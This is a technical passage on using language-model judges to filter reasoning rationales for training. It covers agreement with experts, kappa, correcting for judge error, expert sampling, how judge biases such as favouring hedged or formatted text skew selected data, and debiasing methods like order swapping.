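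An expert reference doesn't make a weak judge reliable. When ten judge models scored the same Llama-3.3-70B rationales against the experts' steps, the seven larger ones gave average scores between 0.52 and 0.55. The three smallest, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave averages between 0.70 and 0.89.

Most studies report simpler measures of agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared agreement rates from 13 of them. Across those 13, judges agreed with experts in 66% to 96% of cases, with a median of 83%. Agreement was higher on narrow tasks, such as checking individual statements in a hospital record (89%), than on mental-health counselling (73%). The median may overstate agreement if researchers whose judges did badly were less likely to publish their agreement rates.

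The agreement rate also depends on how agreement is defined. In one of the reviewed studies, the judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. The first standard is very easy to meet because, when experts are divided on a yes-or-no verdict, any verdict the judge gives will match at least one of them.

Correlation is unaffected by a constant difference between the judge's scores and the experts'. If a judge scores every rationale exactly one point higher than the experts do, its scores correlate perfectly with theirs, but a developer who keeps every rationale above a fixed score would keep too many.

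Disagreement among experts also limits how closely a judge can agree with them. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that on complex reasoning tasks, judges agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. On HealthBench, a large benchmark of health conversations, agreement scores were 0.57–0.71 between judge and physician and 0.57–0.73 between physicians. Low agreement on such tasks may therefore reflect real uncertainty rather than a bad judge. However, equal agreement doesn't make a judge as good as a physician for selecting data, because the judge may be consistently biased while physicians differ from one another at random.

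Wang, Xia and colleagues measured agreement on each step of calculating medical quantities, such as kidney function, from a patient's notes. Two medical experts, some non-experts and a judge model marked models' answers to 46 questions. The judge compared the formula and the patient's values with trusted references, but checked the arithmetic without a reference.

| Step | Expert with expert | Judge with expert | Non-expert with expert |
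|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the formula | 84.8% | 90.2% | 72.3% |
| Taking values from the notes | 84.8% | 78.3% | 78.1% |
| Doing the calculation | 89.1% | 88.1% | 66.6% |
| Giving the final answer | 95.7% | 97.8% | 91.3% |

The judge agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, except when it checked the values taken from the notes. That gap is about three questions out of 46, so it could be chance. The judge showed a clearer weakness in naming the type of error. It agreed with experts on arithmetic errors in 73.9% of cases and on misread clinical findings in 76.1%, compared with 95.7% and 87.0% for the non-experts. A developer who wants the judge to explain why a step is wrong should check those explanations separately from the verdicts.

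A judge can also be reliable on one criterion and poor on another. Bokov and colleagues tuned a judge's instructions separately for each criterion, using scores from six physicians, and tested it on cases held back from the tuning. On a scale from 0 to 3, the judge's average error was 0.50 for the treatment plan and 0.63 for factual accuracy, but 1.07 for safety and 1.67 for the quality of the final conclusion. Tuning had halved the error on factual accuracy but had not improved the scoring of safety or conclusions. Averaging the error over all the criteria would have hidden that the judge was of little use for scoring conclusions.

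### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is hard to interpret because two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller approves. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If 95% of rationales are correct, a judge that approves everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

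In the invented example, suppose experts read all 10,000 rationales and make no mistakes. The following counts combine the plain and hedged rationales.

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5,740 | 1,260 | 7,000 |
| Wrong | 720 | 2,280 | 3,000 |
| Total | 6,460 | 3,540 | 10,000 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 5,740 + 2,280 = 8,020 rationales, or 80.2%. The experts approve 70% and the judge approves 64.6%, so the agreement expected by chance is

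pₑ = 0.70 × 0.646 + 0.30 × 0.354 = 0.558

and kappa is (0.802 − 0.558) / (1 − 0.558) = 0.55. An agreement rate that sounds high therefore covers only a little more than half the distance between chance and perfection. Li, Li and colleagues give a real case with nearly the same figures, in which raw agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59. Across the ten studies whose kappas they compared, the median was 0.78.

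Kappa doesn't show the direction of a judge's errors, but a developer can often work it out from kappa and the approval counts together. Lasik and colleagues compared the judge DeepSeek-V4-Pro with their experts on 743 answers and found a kappa of 0.649. The judge accepted 270 answers and the experts accepted 220. These figures imply that the judge accepted about 83 answers that the experts rejected, and rejected about 33 that they accepted. That is 16% of the answers the experts rejected and 15% of those they accepted, so the judge was about equally prone to both errors. It accepted more answers than the experts did because most of the answers were wrong, not because it was lenient.

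Agreement among the experts, measured with a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.921. This probably overstates how well experts agree, because Lasik and colleagues calculated it on the 15 control answers after using those same answers to exclude the outlier.

### What a single agreement figure hides

In the invented example, the judge approves 40% of the wrong hedged rationales and 20% of the wrong plain ones. Neither raw agreement nor kappa shows this, even when the developer calculates them separately for each style.

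| Style | Raw agreement | Kappa | Correct rationales rejected | Wrong rationales approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.0% | 0.56 | 20% | 20% |
| Hedged | 81.0% | 0.53 | 10% | 40% |

Raw agreement with the experts is slightly higher for hedged rationales, even though the judge accepts twice as large a share of the incorrect ones as it does in the other style. The judge is more lenient towards hedged rationales whether or not they are correct, and because most of them are correct, this leniency produces more right verdicts than wrong ones. The developer can see the problem only by measuring separately, within each style, how often the judge accepts incorrect rationales and how often it rejects correct ones.

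The two kinds of error also have different costs. Rejecting a correct rationale wastes an example, while approving a wrong one teaches the student a mistake. (The section "Turning scores into a training set" covers how the difference between styles changes the mix of the data that the judge keeps.)

### Recovering the true share of correct rationales

In the invented example, 70% of the rationales are correct, but the judge approves 64.6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that a judge's approval rate is generally a biased estimate of the true share of correct texts. It describes the judge with two figures that can be calculated from experts' labels. *Sensitivity*, q₁, is the share of correct texts that the judge approves, here 5,740 / 7,000 = 82%. *Specificity*, q₀, is the share of wrong texts that it rejects, here 2,280 / 3,000 = 76%.

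If θ is the true share of correct rationales, the judge's approvals consist of correct rationales that it recognises and wrong ones that it lets through:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1) = (0.646 + 0.76 − 1) / (0.82 + 0.76 − 1) = 0.406 / 0.58 = 0.70

The correction recovers the true figure, but it doesn't identify which rationales are wrong, so the filtered dataset is no better than before. The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor. A judge that approves correct and wrong rationales equally often has q₁ + q₀ = 1, which makes the denominator zero. When the denominator is close to zero, a small error in the experts' estimates produces a large error in θ.

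Even with a fairly good judge, the correction may not be worth making for a single dataset. Suppose experts label 300 rationales drawn at random from the 10,000. If the developer uses those labels to estimate sensitivity and specificity and then applies the formula, the result has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Counting how many of the 300 the experts approved gives a margin of about five points. The correction is more useful when the developer wants to reuse the judge on later batches without paying for new expert labels.

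According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the formula can be reused only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new texts as on the expert-labelled sample. A judge with a stylistic bias fails this condition whenever the mix of styles changes. In the invented example, if half the rationales in the next batch were hedged, the judge would approve 68.5% of the batch, and the formula would estimate that 77% of the rationales were correct when the true share was still 70%.

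Applying the pooled rates to each style separately gives worse estimates, with 88% of the hedged rationales and 66% of the plain ones counted as correct. A developer might conclude from this that hedging is a sign of quality. Using each style's own sensitivity and specificity gives an estimate of 70% for both.

### When the experts make mistakes

These calculations assume the experts' labels are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the experts also make errors, the estimated rates measure the judge's agreement with the experts rather than its accuracy.

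The distortion can be large. If the experts in the invented example mislabelled a random 10% of the correct rationales and a random 10% of the wrong ones, they would approve 66% of the rationales. Measured against their labels, the judge's sensitivity would appear as 79% instead of 82%, and its specificity as 64% instead of 76%. Many of the judge's apparent false approvals would be correct rationales that an expert had wrongly rejected.

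A developer who knows the experts' error rates can undo this. Let a be the share of all rationales that are correct and approved by the judge, and b the share that are wrong and approved by it. In this example, the judge and the expert both approve 52.4% of the rationales, and the judge alone approves another 12.2%. This gives two equations:

0.9a + 0.1b = 0.524

0.1a + 0.9b = 0.122

The solution is a = 0.574 and b = 0.072. Correcting the experts' approval rate in the same way gives the true share of correct rationales, (0.66 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.70. The judge's true sensitivity is therefore 0.574 / 0.70 = 82%. It approves 0.072 / 0.30 = 24% of wrong rationales, so its specificity is 76%.

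The method assumes that, among equally correct rationales, the expert's errors are unrelated to the judge's. This fails if a smooth but invalid argument fools them both, and their agreement would then make the judge look more accurate than it is. A small panel could discuss some of the rationales at length, instead of reading them once, to estimate the experts' error rates and look for such cases.

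### Drawing the expert sample

A simple random sample is a poor way to find a difference in the judge's errors between styles. In the invented example, only 6% of the rationales are both hedged and wrong, so a random sample of 300 would contain about 18 of them. The judge would approve about 7 of those 18, and about 14 of the 72 that are plain and wrong. The first rate is about twice the second, but with only 18 hedged cases, the gap could easily be due to chance.

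Sampling equal numbers of hedged and unhedged rationales requires fewer rationales than sampling at random. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 900 rationales drawn at random, but only about 520 if half were hedged. At ten minutes per rationale, the smaller sample saves more than 60 hours of an expert's time.

If the sample has equal numbers of plain and hedged rationales, the developer needs to reweight the results before combining them. Plain rationales are four times as common as hedged ones in the full dataset, so each should count four times as much. Without the weights, the judge's specificity would appear to be 70% instead of 76%.

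The sample should include rationales that the judge rejected. If experts read only the approved ones, they would find that 10% of the plain rationales and 16% of the hedged ones were wrong, which understates the difference in the judge's leniency. They would also miss the correct rationales that the judge rejected.

A developer has to decide which groups to compare before drawing the sample. The tests that change one feature at a time can suggest features to group by, such as length or confident wording. Part of the sample should still be random, because the judge may have a preference that nobody thought to test.

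Experts should give their verdicts before they see the judge's. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which a model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though some explanations contained errors. An expert who sees the judge's verdict first may be influenced in the same way, which would raise the measured agreement between expert and judge without making either more accurate.

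At least two experts should label some of the same rationales, so that the developer knows how much experts agree before evaluating the judge. Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 49 medical studies and found that 13 used no human evaluators and the rest used a median of three. They recommend adding experts until each new one changes the measured agreement by less than 0.05, and settling disagreements by discussion instead of a vote. If the experts still disagree, the developer can record the rationale as disputed and leave it out when calculating the judge's error rates, because there is no agreed answer to compare with the judge's label.

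## Turning scores into a training set

Once a developer knows how a judge behaves, the developer has to decide how strictly to use its verdicts when choosing which rationales to keep. The amount of bias that enters the data depends on this selection rule as well as on the judge.

### How selection changes the mix

The *keep rate* of a style is the share of its rationales that pass the judge and enter the training set. Let q be the share of rationales with some feature, such as hedging, before selection, and q′ the share afterwards. If k₁ is the keep rate of rationales with the feature and k₀ the keep rate of the others, then

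q′ / (1 − q′) = q / (1 − q) × k₁ / k₀

The fraction q / (1 − q) is the feature's *odds*, the number of rationales that have it divided by the number that don't. Out of N rationales, Nq have the feature and Nqk₁ of those survive, while N(1 − q)k₀ of the others survive. Dividing the first number of survivors by the second cancels N and gives the formula.

In the invented example, 70% of the rationales in each style are correct. The keep rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75% for hedged rationales and 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% for plain ones. Filtering raises the odds that a rationale is hedged from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.62 = 0.302, or a share of 23.2%.

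| | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged rationales | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Plain rationales | 8,000 | 4,960 |
| Share hedged | 20% | 23.2% |
| Share correct | 70% | 88.9% |
| Share of the wrong rationales that are hedged | 20% | 33.3% |

The filter improves the data but also biases it, and a developer who checked only correctness would notice only the improvement. The bias is strongest among the wrong rationales that pass the filter. A third of those are hedged, so the student is trained on a disproportionate share of wrong rationales in cautious language.

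The mix of styles depends only on the ratio of the keep rates. A judge that kept half as many rationales of each style would produce a dataset half the size with the same 23.2% share.

The mix can also change without bias, because one style may really be worse. If only half of the hedged rationales were correct, a perfect judge would lower their share from 20% to 15.2%. The invented judge, with the same approval rates as before, would raise it to 20.8%. A developer who checked only whether the mix had changed would see almost no change, even though the judge was just as biased. Measuring error rates separately for each style would still reveal the bias.

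### Repeating the cycle

In methods like STaR, the student trained on one round of selected rationales writes the candidates for the next. If the ratio of keep rates stays the same, each round multiplies the odds by it again, so after t rounds they are

q / (1 − q) × (k₁ / k₀)^t

In the invented example, the hedged share reaches 26.8% after two rounds and about 63% after ten.

This calculation assumes that the student exactly reproduces the share of hedging in its training data, that it writes all the candidates for the next round, and that the keep rates never change. The first assumption roughly holds for some habits. In the chemistry experiment by Aneesh and colleagues, the trained student expressed second thoughts about as often as its writer model did. But if a developer restarts from the original model in each round, as Zelikman and colleagues did, that model's own habits may pull the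 share back toward its starting level.

Constant keep rates are less plausible, because the filter is meant to make the student more accurate, and this judge is less biased on correct rationales. Suppose every rationale from the second round onwards is correct. The ratio of keep rates then falls from 1.21 to 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. Even then, the student drifts towards hedging, with a hedged share of about 47% after ten rounds instead of 63%.

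### A threshold or the best of several candidates

With a threshold, the developer keeps every rationale that scores above a fixed mark. Raising the mark usually makes a stylistic bias worse. Suppose the scores in each style follow a bell curve with the same spread, and hedging adds 0.3 standard deviations to a rationale's score. A threshold that keeps half of the plain rationales keeps 62% of the hedged ones, which raises the hedged share from 20% to 23.6%. A threshold that keeps only 5% of the plain rationales, about as strict as the filter in STAR-1, keeps 8.9% of the hedged ones and raises the hedged share to 30.9%.

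The alternative is to have the writer model produce several candidates for each question and keep the one the judge likes best. This preserves the mix of questions, because every question contributes one rationale, whereas a threshold can remove hard questions altogether. But it gives the judge's taste more influence. If each of n candidates has an independent probability q of being hedged, and the judge always prefers hedging, it picks a hedged rationale with probability

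1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 20%, that is 59% of questions for four candidates and 83% for eight. If the student then reproduced the 59% rate and the developer repeated the process with four candidates, the share would rise to 97%.

Even a judge that never picks a wrong rationale when a correct one is available can do damage if it prefers hedged rationales among the correct ones. Keeping every rationale that this judge marks correct would leave the share of hedged rationales at 20%. Keeping only its top choice of four candidates per question would raise the share to about 46%, because most questions have more than one correct candidate, so the preference often affects the choice. The judge would still look almost perfectly accurate in any comparison with experts.

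The candidates for a question must differ in style for this to happen. If the writer model hedges all of its answers to some questions and none to others, the judge can't choose between hedged and unhedged answers to the same question. Pooling candidates from several writer models makes large differences in style more likely.

In *The Signal Is in the Steps*, Just, Ko and Jia (2025) showed how much the choice between correct rationales can matter. They pooled correct traces from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B for 817 mathematics problems, made different selections of one trace per problem, and fine-tuned the same student on each selection. The table gives the average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

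| Rule for choosing among correct traces | Qwen2.5-7B student | Qwen2.5-32B student |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.7% | 65.1% |
| Whole trace most predictable to the student | 41.2% | 63.2% |
| Individual steps most predictable to the student | 44.0% | 72.6% |

The second rule picks the trace with the lowest perplexity under the student. The third scores each step given only the question and a few preceding steps, then averages over the steps, so long steps count no more than short ones. Just and colleagues found that scores for whole traces depended heavily on filler such as "Okay" and "So", and that repetition improved them. In one trace that calculated the answer 177 three times, the student gave the last digit a probability of 16% the first time and 99.99% the third time.

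This experiment didn't use a judge model. But some judges favour text that is predictable to them, and such a judge might pick the same fluent, repetitive traces. Training the larger student on these traces gave a slightly lower average than training it on randomly chosen ones.

Selecting among correct traces can also change features that nobody meant to select for. *NEX* (2026) scores traces by the activity of a model's neurons. When several traces reached the right answer, the highest-scoring ones were shorter and contained fewer signs of backtracking than randomly chosen ones. A student trained on them might backtrack less, which could help on easy problems and hurt on those that need a second attempt.

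### Combining several scores

Many filters ask the judge for several scores. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LegalOne*, built a family of models for Chinese law this way. A writer model worked through court cases in stages, such as finding the facts, identifying the dispute and retrieving the relevant statutes. A model then merged the stages into one rationale and removed any mention of the retrieved material. After simple checks for truncated and duplicated texts, a judge read each question, rationale and answer and gave scores from 1 to 10 for:

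- the validity and completeness of the reasoning
- the consistency of the reasoning
- the agreement between the reasoning and the answer
- conciseness
- fluency and legal style
- the overall value of the example for teaching legal reasoning.

The developers discarded an example if any of these scores was below 7.

Under this rule, failing any one criterion excludes a rationale, so a legally sound rationale in clumsy prose fails just as an invalid one does. Small preferences also compound across criteria. Suppose plain rationales pass each criterion 90% of the time and hedged ones 95% of the time. If the six scores were independent, 53% of the plain rationales and 74% of the hedged ones would pass all six, and the hedged share would rise from 20% to 25.7%. A judge's scores for the same text usually rise and fall together, so the true effect would probably be smaller. A developer worried about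 style could exclude rationales only for failing the criteria that concern validity.

Li, Chen and colleagues compared whole stages of training, so their results don't isolate what the judge contributed. An 8-billion-parameter base model fine-tuned on the final data scored 52.6% on questions from China's legal qualification exam, compared with 44.6% for the official reasoning model of the same size. At 1.7 billion parameters, the fine-tuned model scored 26.3%, slightly below the official model's 28.1%. The data evidently helped the larger model, but unfiltered data might have helped as much. A threshold of 7 would remove little of the data if the judge scored as generously as the medical judge that had no expert references.

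### Filtering steps or whole solutions

A judge that scores single steps gives the developer a further choice: cut out the bad steps, or discard every solution that contains one. Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, tried both. Their method, CaSE, asks a judge whether each step is relevant to the question and whether it follows from the steps before it. The judge sees only the question and the earlier steps:

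verdict on step k = judge(stepₖ | question, step₁, …, stepₖ₋₁)

Do and colleagues wanted to prevent hindsight, in which a judge that has read the whole solution rates an early flawed step too leniently because the ending looks right. They had mathematics teaching experts label the steps of 200 solutions, and compared CaSE with judges that read whole solutions. CaSE was much better at judging whether steps were correct. On one of the two sets of problems, it raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on this task from 72% to 93%. Accuracy barely changed for relevance and coherence, the two qualities that CaSE used to filter training data.

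Do and colleagues tested step-level filtering by removing low-scoring steps from s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces. To test whole-solution filtering, they chose 1,000 solutions in which every step passed from a pool of 159,000 written by a Gemini model. They compared this set with s1K, 1,000 examples that other researchers had picked from the same pool for difficulty, variety and quality. Both kinds of filtering improved student models' results on math and science benchmarks. Whole-solution filtering produced larger gains, but the two experiments began with different data, so this doesn't show which method is better.

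The table gives the detailed results for whole-solution filtering, in per cent.

| Student | Accuracy, s1K | Accuracy, CaSE | Coherence, s1K | Coherence, CaSE | Relevance, s1K | Relevance, CaSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 16.7 | 18.9 | 30.0 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 42.2 |
| 8B | 18.9 | 24.4 | 40.0 | 41.1 | 47.8 | 45.6 |
| 32B | 30.0 | 36.7 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 60.0 |

Accuracy is the most trustworthy column, because CaSE itself scored the students' coherence and relevance. A student that had only learned to write what CaSE scores highly would also have improved on those. The accuracy gains are modest in absolute terms. All the percentages are multiples of one-ninetieth, which is what three attempts at each of 30 problems would produce. If that was the setup, the 32B student's gain amounts to two problems.

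Requiring every step to pass favours short solutions, and therefore easy problems, even if the judge has no bias towards them. If each step independently has a 95% chance of passing, whatever its length or style, a 10-step solution survives 60% of the time and a 50-step solution 8% of the time. A developer could instead allow a fixed proportion of steps to fail.

Cutting steps avoids this but leaves gaps in the argument. Hwang and colleagues shortened the traces in s1K-1.1 in several ways and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each version. The averages cover three benchmarks in mathematics and science.

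| Version of the traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 73.5% |
| Beginning and end only | 75.2% |
| Random selection of steps | 70.9% |
| Steps very similar to recent ones removed | 73.9% |
| Compressed by Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.1% |

Dropping the middle of each trace, without looking at its content, worked best. This suggests a control for any step-level filter, which is to train a second student on traces with the same number of steps removed from the middle. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether the judge found the bad steps or the traces were too long. Compression did poorly, which is a reason not to let a model rewrite traces as it filters them. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the rewriting disrupted the traces' wording and structure.

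### What answer filters achieved in OpenThoughts

The most extensive public test of filtering is in the OpenThoughts project. For each of three subjects, Guha and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers with reasoning, applied a filter, and sampled 31,600 of the answers that passed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. The baselines were a random 31,600 of the answers and the full 63,200, which takes twice as much training.

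| Filter | Mathematics data | Programming data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all 63,200 answers) | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini judges the answer correct | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |
| Answer agrees with the majority | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| Word-based classifier (fastText) | 40.7 | 42.3 | 36.8 |
| Shortest 8 of 16 answers | 41.1 | 42.0 | 36.2 |
| Longest 8 of 16 answers | 40.5 | 41.0 | 37.5 |
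| GPT-4o-mini finds only one language | 41.1 | 40.6 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini finds no long paragraphs | 38.0 | 30.3 | 35.9 |

The standard errors are mostly 0.3 to 0.5 points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. No filter clearly beat keeping everything, so Guha and colleagues skipped this step in their final dataset.

That conclusion depends on the baseline. Compared with training on a random half of the same size, no filter helped in mathematics, but nearly all helped in programming, by up to 2.5 points. A developer who already has the answers and enough compute to train on all of them loses nothing by doing so. One with a fixed training budget might still gain from a filter in some subjects.

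The judge's verification worked particularly badly in mathematics. On the mathematics benchmarks, students trained on verified answers scored 61.4, compared with 64.8 for those trained on the random half. GPT-4o-mini had to judge whether each answer was correct without a reference. It is much weaker at mathematics than DeepSeek-R1, so it may have rejected correct solutions to problems too hard for it.

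Two of the other filters show the effect of selecting on form. Guha and colleagues trained the programming classifier to distinguish DeepSeek-R1's answers from GPT-4o-mini's. Since DeepSeek-R1 had written all the candidates, the classifier can only have picked the answers most typical of DeepSeek-R1's writing, yet it was the best filter for that subject. The paragraph filter used GPT-4o-mini to reject answers with any paragraph over 750 words. Programming scores were 9.5 points lower with this filter than with the random half, a much larger change than the gains from the answer filters. One possible reason is that a long program without blank lines counts as a single paragraph, so the filter may have removed many answers with substantial code.

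Models were more useful for choosing questions than for choosing answers. Keeping the programming questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest gave 43.0, against 39.7 for random questions. For mathematics, keeping the questions that drew the longest replies from GPT-4.1-mini gave 41.9, against 35.2. But using the length of GPT-4o-mini's replies instead gave 6.8, which suggests that something went badly wrong with that selection. A developer should read a sample of what any filter keeps before training on it.

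### When to leave the data unfiltered

Later experiments have strengthened the case for keeping wrong answers in mathematics. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 48,000 solutions to 3,000 problems. Of these solutions, 22,222 had the right answer and 25,778 had the wrong one. They trained some students only on solutions with right answers and others only on solutions with wrong answers. On five mathematics benchmarks, the students trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right ones. In science, programming and general knowledge, the two groups' averages mostly differed by about a point or less.

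Adding wrong solutions to the training set helped less as the number of correct ones grew. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 512 correct solutions averaged 20.4% in mathematics, and adding five times as many wrong ones raised this to 26.4%.

Errors may still do harm despite these figures. A wrong solution can be correct until a slip in its last line, and the wrong solutions probably came from harder problems, which may be more useful for training. The students could also already do some mathematics, as in Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment with random digits. A student with little knowledge of drug interactions or tax law has less to counteract a false statement, particularly one that recurs throughout the data.

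Filtering for correct answers can also do harm by removing the hardest questions. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared 1,000 unfiltered traces with the 421 that had correct answers. Training on the full set gave 50.0% on one mathematics competition and 53.3% on another, while training on the correct traces alone gave 43.3% and 33.3%. Part of the gap must come from the filtered set being smaller. But the filter removed mostly long traces on difficult problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,000 tokens to 8,000.

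*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) shows how much filtering can skew a training set toward easier tasks. Its data came from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles whose evaluation tasks are harder than its training tasks. Keeping only correct traces of at most 16,000 tokens would have retained 66% of training inputs (619 of 935) but only 3.5% of evaluation inputs (4 of 113), reducing the evaluation share of inputs from 10.8% to 0.6%. The researchers instead admitted longer traces and kept up to two for each evaluation input, so 13% of their final examples came from evaluation tasks.

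Other results favour filtering. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a student to carry out tasks on websites. The student completed 41.5% of 381 test tasks when trained on the 2,322 attempts that a judge had marked as successful, and 37.0% when trained on all 2,999 attempts, including the failures. The difference of about 17 tasks could be chance, but failures plausibly do more harm here because they demonstrate actions that don't work. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that an older student, Llama-2-7B-Chat, generally did better when trained on data selected by DeepSeek-V3 than on random data. Its results suggest that quality matters most when the dataset is small.

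Removing only traces with specific defects is a middle course. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) trained a student model to write proofs, using traces in which a struggling model received hints. Removing 121 traces in which the generation had failed raised the number of attempts scoring at least 6 from 25 to 41. Removing another 219 traces, in which the model made no progress even with the maximum level of hinting, mainly helped the student finish its answers. These filters depend less on a judge's preferences because the defects are easier to define than overall quality.

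Nearly all of these experiments measured the student by its final answers, which is the wrong measure if people will read its reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) checked the steps of a medical model before and after training on another model's rationales. The share of faulty steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5% on 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, so a filter on final answers would miss these faults.

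Leaving the data unfiltered is therefore a serious option when the writer model is strong, the student already knows the subject, the judge has no trusted reference, and the developer has the budget to train on everything. It is a poor choice when the errors are false facts the student can't recognise or when the quality of the explanation matters in itself. An unfiltered set also avoids only the judge's bias and still contains the writer model's habits.

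A small trial can help the developer decide. The developer trains one student on the judge's selection, one on a random sample of the same size and one on all the data. If the first student beats the second, the judge's selection is better than chance. If the first doesn't also beat the third, the filter only saves training time, which the developer has to weigh against the cost of running the judge and the bias it adds.

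## Reducing the bias

A developer who decides to filter can try to make the filter less biased. The simplest methods change only how the developer queries the judge. More demanding methods add a second model, retrain the judge or rely on agreement among several models.

### Swapping the order and changing the instructions

In an *order swap*, the judge compares the same two texts twice, with their positions reversed the second time. If it picks the same text both times, the verdict stands; otherwise the pair counts as a tie. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared this with three other changes. The first used a rubric to have the judge also score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. The second required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, and the third combined the rubric, the analysis and the order swap.

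Soumik tested five judges on 400 pairs of chatbot replies from MT-Bench that people had already compared, and on about 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one reply is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the benchmark's label, with MT-Bench before the slash and LLMBar after it.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Order swap | Rubric | Step-by-step analysis | Combination |
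|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.0 / 84.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 60.0 / 74.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 64.0 / 71.9 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 67.2 / 58.5 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 82.0 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

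The order swap helped slightly on MT-Bench and hurt every judge on LLMBar, largely because of ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, but Gemini 2.5 Flash called only 4% ties with the plain prompt. The swap raised this to 13%, so part of its improvement probably came from more ties rather than better choices. Ties are always errors on LLMBar because one reply in each pair is better.

Ties matter less when choosing between two rationales, because they can be settled at random. Swapping the order then turns a bias towards one position into noise, which does less harm. With some judges, though, few of the choices would reflect the judge's opinion. DeepSeek-R1 kept only about a fifth of its choices between nearly equal answers when the order changed, so the other four-fifths would be random.

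Swapping the order of a pair can't remove a judge's preference for something in the text itself, such as formatting. Soumik also showed the judges 50 pairs of texts with the same content, one with headings and bullet points and the other in plain prose. The share of choices for the formatted version minus the share for the prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73–97% of the time.

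Step-by-step analysis lowered the score to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude, while swapping the order barely changed it. The preference for formatting was strongest on technical subjects, and on mathematics both judges chose the formatted version every time. Soumik recommends making the formatting uniform before judging. For a rationale dataset, the developer can strip the formatting from the copy that the judge reads and train on the original.

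Length bias is harder to reduce. Soumik paired short answers with padded versions that were nearly three times as long but added no facts. With the combined method, preference for the longer version rose in four of the five judges. On the same kind of scale, GPT-4o went from −0.04 to +0.28 and Llama from +0.44 to +0.56. Step-by-step analysis alone took GPT-4o to +0.26, so the rubric was not the main cause of its increase. The method that agreed best with people on chat replies could therefore be a poor choice for rationales, which vary widely in length.

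### Splitting the verdict into five choices

To reduce self-preference, Yang, Hu and colleagues had the judge compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices as the verdict. The idea is that a familiar style can sway an overall impression more easily than it can sway five specific comparisons.

In tests on four judges that strongly favoured their own answers over equally good ones, this method reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, and the judges remained about as good at recognising clearly better answers. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before the verdict was less effective and sometimes slightly increased the bias.

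The reduction varied widely between judges. LongCat-Flash-Chat's self-preference fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09, so given the overall average, the other three judges' reductions must have averaged less than 20%. The experiment doesn't show whether the method would correct the opposite bias, which nearly half of the 20 models in the same study had.

Asking five questions also can't help when a judge repeats a mistake it made when writing the solution. If it rates its own wrong solution as correct, it will probably choose that solution for accuracy and logic too. The test used chat requests and compared answers of similar quality, so it measured which acceptable answer a judge prefers, not whether it approves wrong ones.

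### A second model that looks for bias

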